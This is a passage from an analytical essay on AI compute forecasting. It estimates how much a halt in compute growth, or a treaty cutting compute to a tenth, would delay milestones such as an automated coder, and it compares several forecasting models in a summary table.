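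A rough calculation shows where the fourfold slowdown comes from. Experimental compute has been growing about threefold a year and human research labour about twofold. In the AI Futures Model, ten times the experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, an estimate informed by interviews and surveys. Extra labour helps much less, so compute accounts for around 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of the speed it would otherwise have had, averaging perhaps 50% over the first 12 years. If larger training runs provided half of all progress before the halt, losing that half as well reduces overall progress to about a quarter of the speed it would otherwise have had.

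The calculation leaves out two opposing effects of automation. AI coders would add labour, which would reduce the slowdown, but they would also become more limited by the shortage of experiments. In the full model, additional coding labour can make research at most 15 times as productive.

In this calculation, progress would halve if training runs stopped growing but experiments were not restricted. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* similarly guessed that capping training runs at their current size would at most double the time until advanced AI. Someone else replied that large experiments probably contribute to better algorithms, in which case a cap would cause a longer delay.

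The date of the halt matters so much partly because, by the rule above, the same slowdown causes a longer delay when the automated coder is further away. On the old trend, it is about 3.2 years away in early 2027 and 1.2 years away in early 2029. A fourfold slowdown would therefore delay it by about 9.6 years if the halt came in early 2027 and 3.6 years if it came in early 2029. But the predicted delay from the later halt is only one year, so the slowdown must also be smaller, less than twofold.

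The delay is smaller because a halt stops compute from growing but leaves the existing stock in use. Experiments can continue as before at first, and research falls behind only as the missing additions build up. If experimental compute would otherwise have tripled every year, developers would have a third as much as they would have had without the halt after one year, and a twenty-seventh after three. An automated coder due in 14 months would therefore arrive before most of the shortfall had built up. A halt in 2029 would also leave developers with up to nine times as much experimental compute as one in 2027, and with better AI to help with the research.

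The model run with a halt in 2027 assumes that training compute stops growing immediately. If only hardware stopped growing, developers could keep enlarging their training runs for one to two and a half years by using spare capacity on chips they already have. With an important milestone only three years away, this could shorten the delay considerably, unless developers took the chips from experiments.

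A funding shortage could also turn a small delay into a much longer one. One critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that AI might automate coding by 2027 at current growth rates, but that if this took until 2028, some plausible financial models would put artificial general intelligence in the mid-2030s or later. The argument holds only if investment falls sharply in between, and the reply to it is very sceptical. Still, the AI Futures run shows that a one-year difference in how close AI is to a milestone can change the delay by several years.

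All of these dates are uncertain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because its estimate of how much AI will help before then is lower. Changing one setting, how much harder or easier each further doubling of the time horizon becomes, can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. If the automated coder would otherwise arrive before 2030, even an immediate halt would delay it by less than nine years.

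### What if developers lost nine tenths of their compute?

A treaty that shut down existing data centres would go further than a halt in growth. Chip failures alone would take a long time to have the same effect. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, the stock would take about 45 years to shrink to a tenth of its size.

In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, cutting a developer's research compute to a tenth makes progress about six times slower than freezing compute at its old level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is on top of the delay from the freeze itself. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. If a developer with frozen compute would take five years to get from one milestone to the next, a developer with a tenth of that compute would take about 30.

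The modification concerns how capabilities build up. Most forecasting models of this kind multiply all the training compute a developer has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency, which gives strange results when compute is suddenly cut. Dividing the total by ten would instantly make the developer's best existing AI model worse, even though that model hasn't changed. Leaving the total alone and multiplying it by a higher algorithmic efficiency would improve the same AI model without any further training, as if new methods could be applied to training that finished years ago.

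The modified version instead adds up training over time, with each year's compute multiplied by the efficiency of that year's algorithms. Right after the cut, the developer adds new training at a tenth of the old rate, so progress becomes ten times slower. It then recovers somewhat as better algorithms make the remaining compute more productive. Once progress has settled down, the slowdown is

(k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

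where k is how much less productive research becomes if experimental compute falls tenfold but algorithms stay the same. With k = 2.5, the slowdown is 4 for β = 0.5, 5 for β = 1 and 6.3 for β = 2. A developer with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and if ideas get harder to find quickly, those additional improvements take a long time. In the extreme case, progress stays ten times slower.

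Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the current rate of software progress. The timing of a cut matters less than the timing of a halt, because a cut immediately reduces the existing stock of compute. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, the median slowdown is about fivefold instead of sixfold. But the delay in years still depends on how much progress remains. A related calculation that also includes an attack on the chip supply chain gives a delay to superintelligence of about 7.5 years. This delay shrinks to six months if the cut comes just before the decisive training run would have finished.

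The modified model may even be too optimistic about the developer's progress. It treats all training as one continuous run, whereas a new architecture often requires training from scratch.

### Which assumptions drive the results?

For each result, the last column of the table gives the assumption that changes it most, out of those that the forecasters varied or that can be tested with simple arithmetic.

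| Forecast | What happens to compute | Result | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | 11.5× yearly growth ends by about 2024 | No estimate for capabilities | Which past trend to extend |
| Nesov | Growth falls from 3.55× to 1.4× a year after 2028 | Next 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years instead of 6 | Spending stops rising |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Follows OpenAI's 2025 projection, slowing after about 2028 | One-month tasks 4 years late at 50% success, 7 years at 80% | Returns to compute stay constant |
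| AI Futures Model, early halt | Stops growing at the start of 2027 | Automated coder 9 years late | Date of the halt |
| AI Futures Model, later halt | Stops growing at the start of 2029 | Automated coder 1 year late | Date of the halt |
| Modified AI Futures Model | Falls to a tenth, then stays constant | Progress 6× slower than with frozen compute | Current rate of software progress |

In Nesov's forecast, continued growth in spending would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward from 2050 to 2034, a much larger effect than any plausible fall in chipmakers' profits would have. In the forecast by Whitfill and co-authors, declining returns to compute add five years to the delay for one-week tasks, while including human researchers changes the delay little. In the AI Futures Model, postponing the halt by two years removes eight of the nine years of delay.

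The forecasters disagree more than the table suggests, because the table compares forecasts for different events. If compute stopped growing completely three years before a milestone would otherwise be reached, the AI Futures Model predicts that reaching it would take about 12 years. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, algorithms alone would have to lengthen the time horizon 35-fold. With the slope of 0.45 and threefold algorithmic progress at the start, that would take around 90 years even for β = 0.5, and over 2,000 years for β = 1.

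Most of this difference probably comes from AI's role in research. In the AI Futures Model, better AI raises research effort even when experimental compute is constant, and later doublings of the time horizon can get easier. Whitfill and his co-authors leave out both effects. Their assumptions suit a world in which experimental compute is the only bottleneck, but AI agents already do a growing part of the research. The AI Futures Model depends on how much those agents will eventually contribute, which nobody has yet measured on a fixed stock of chips.
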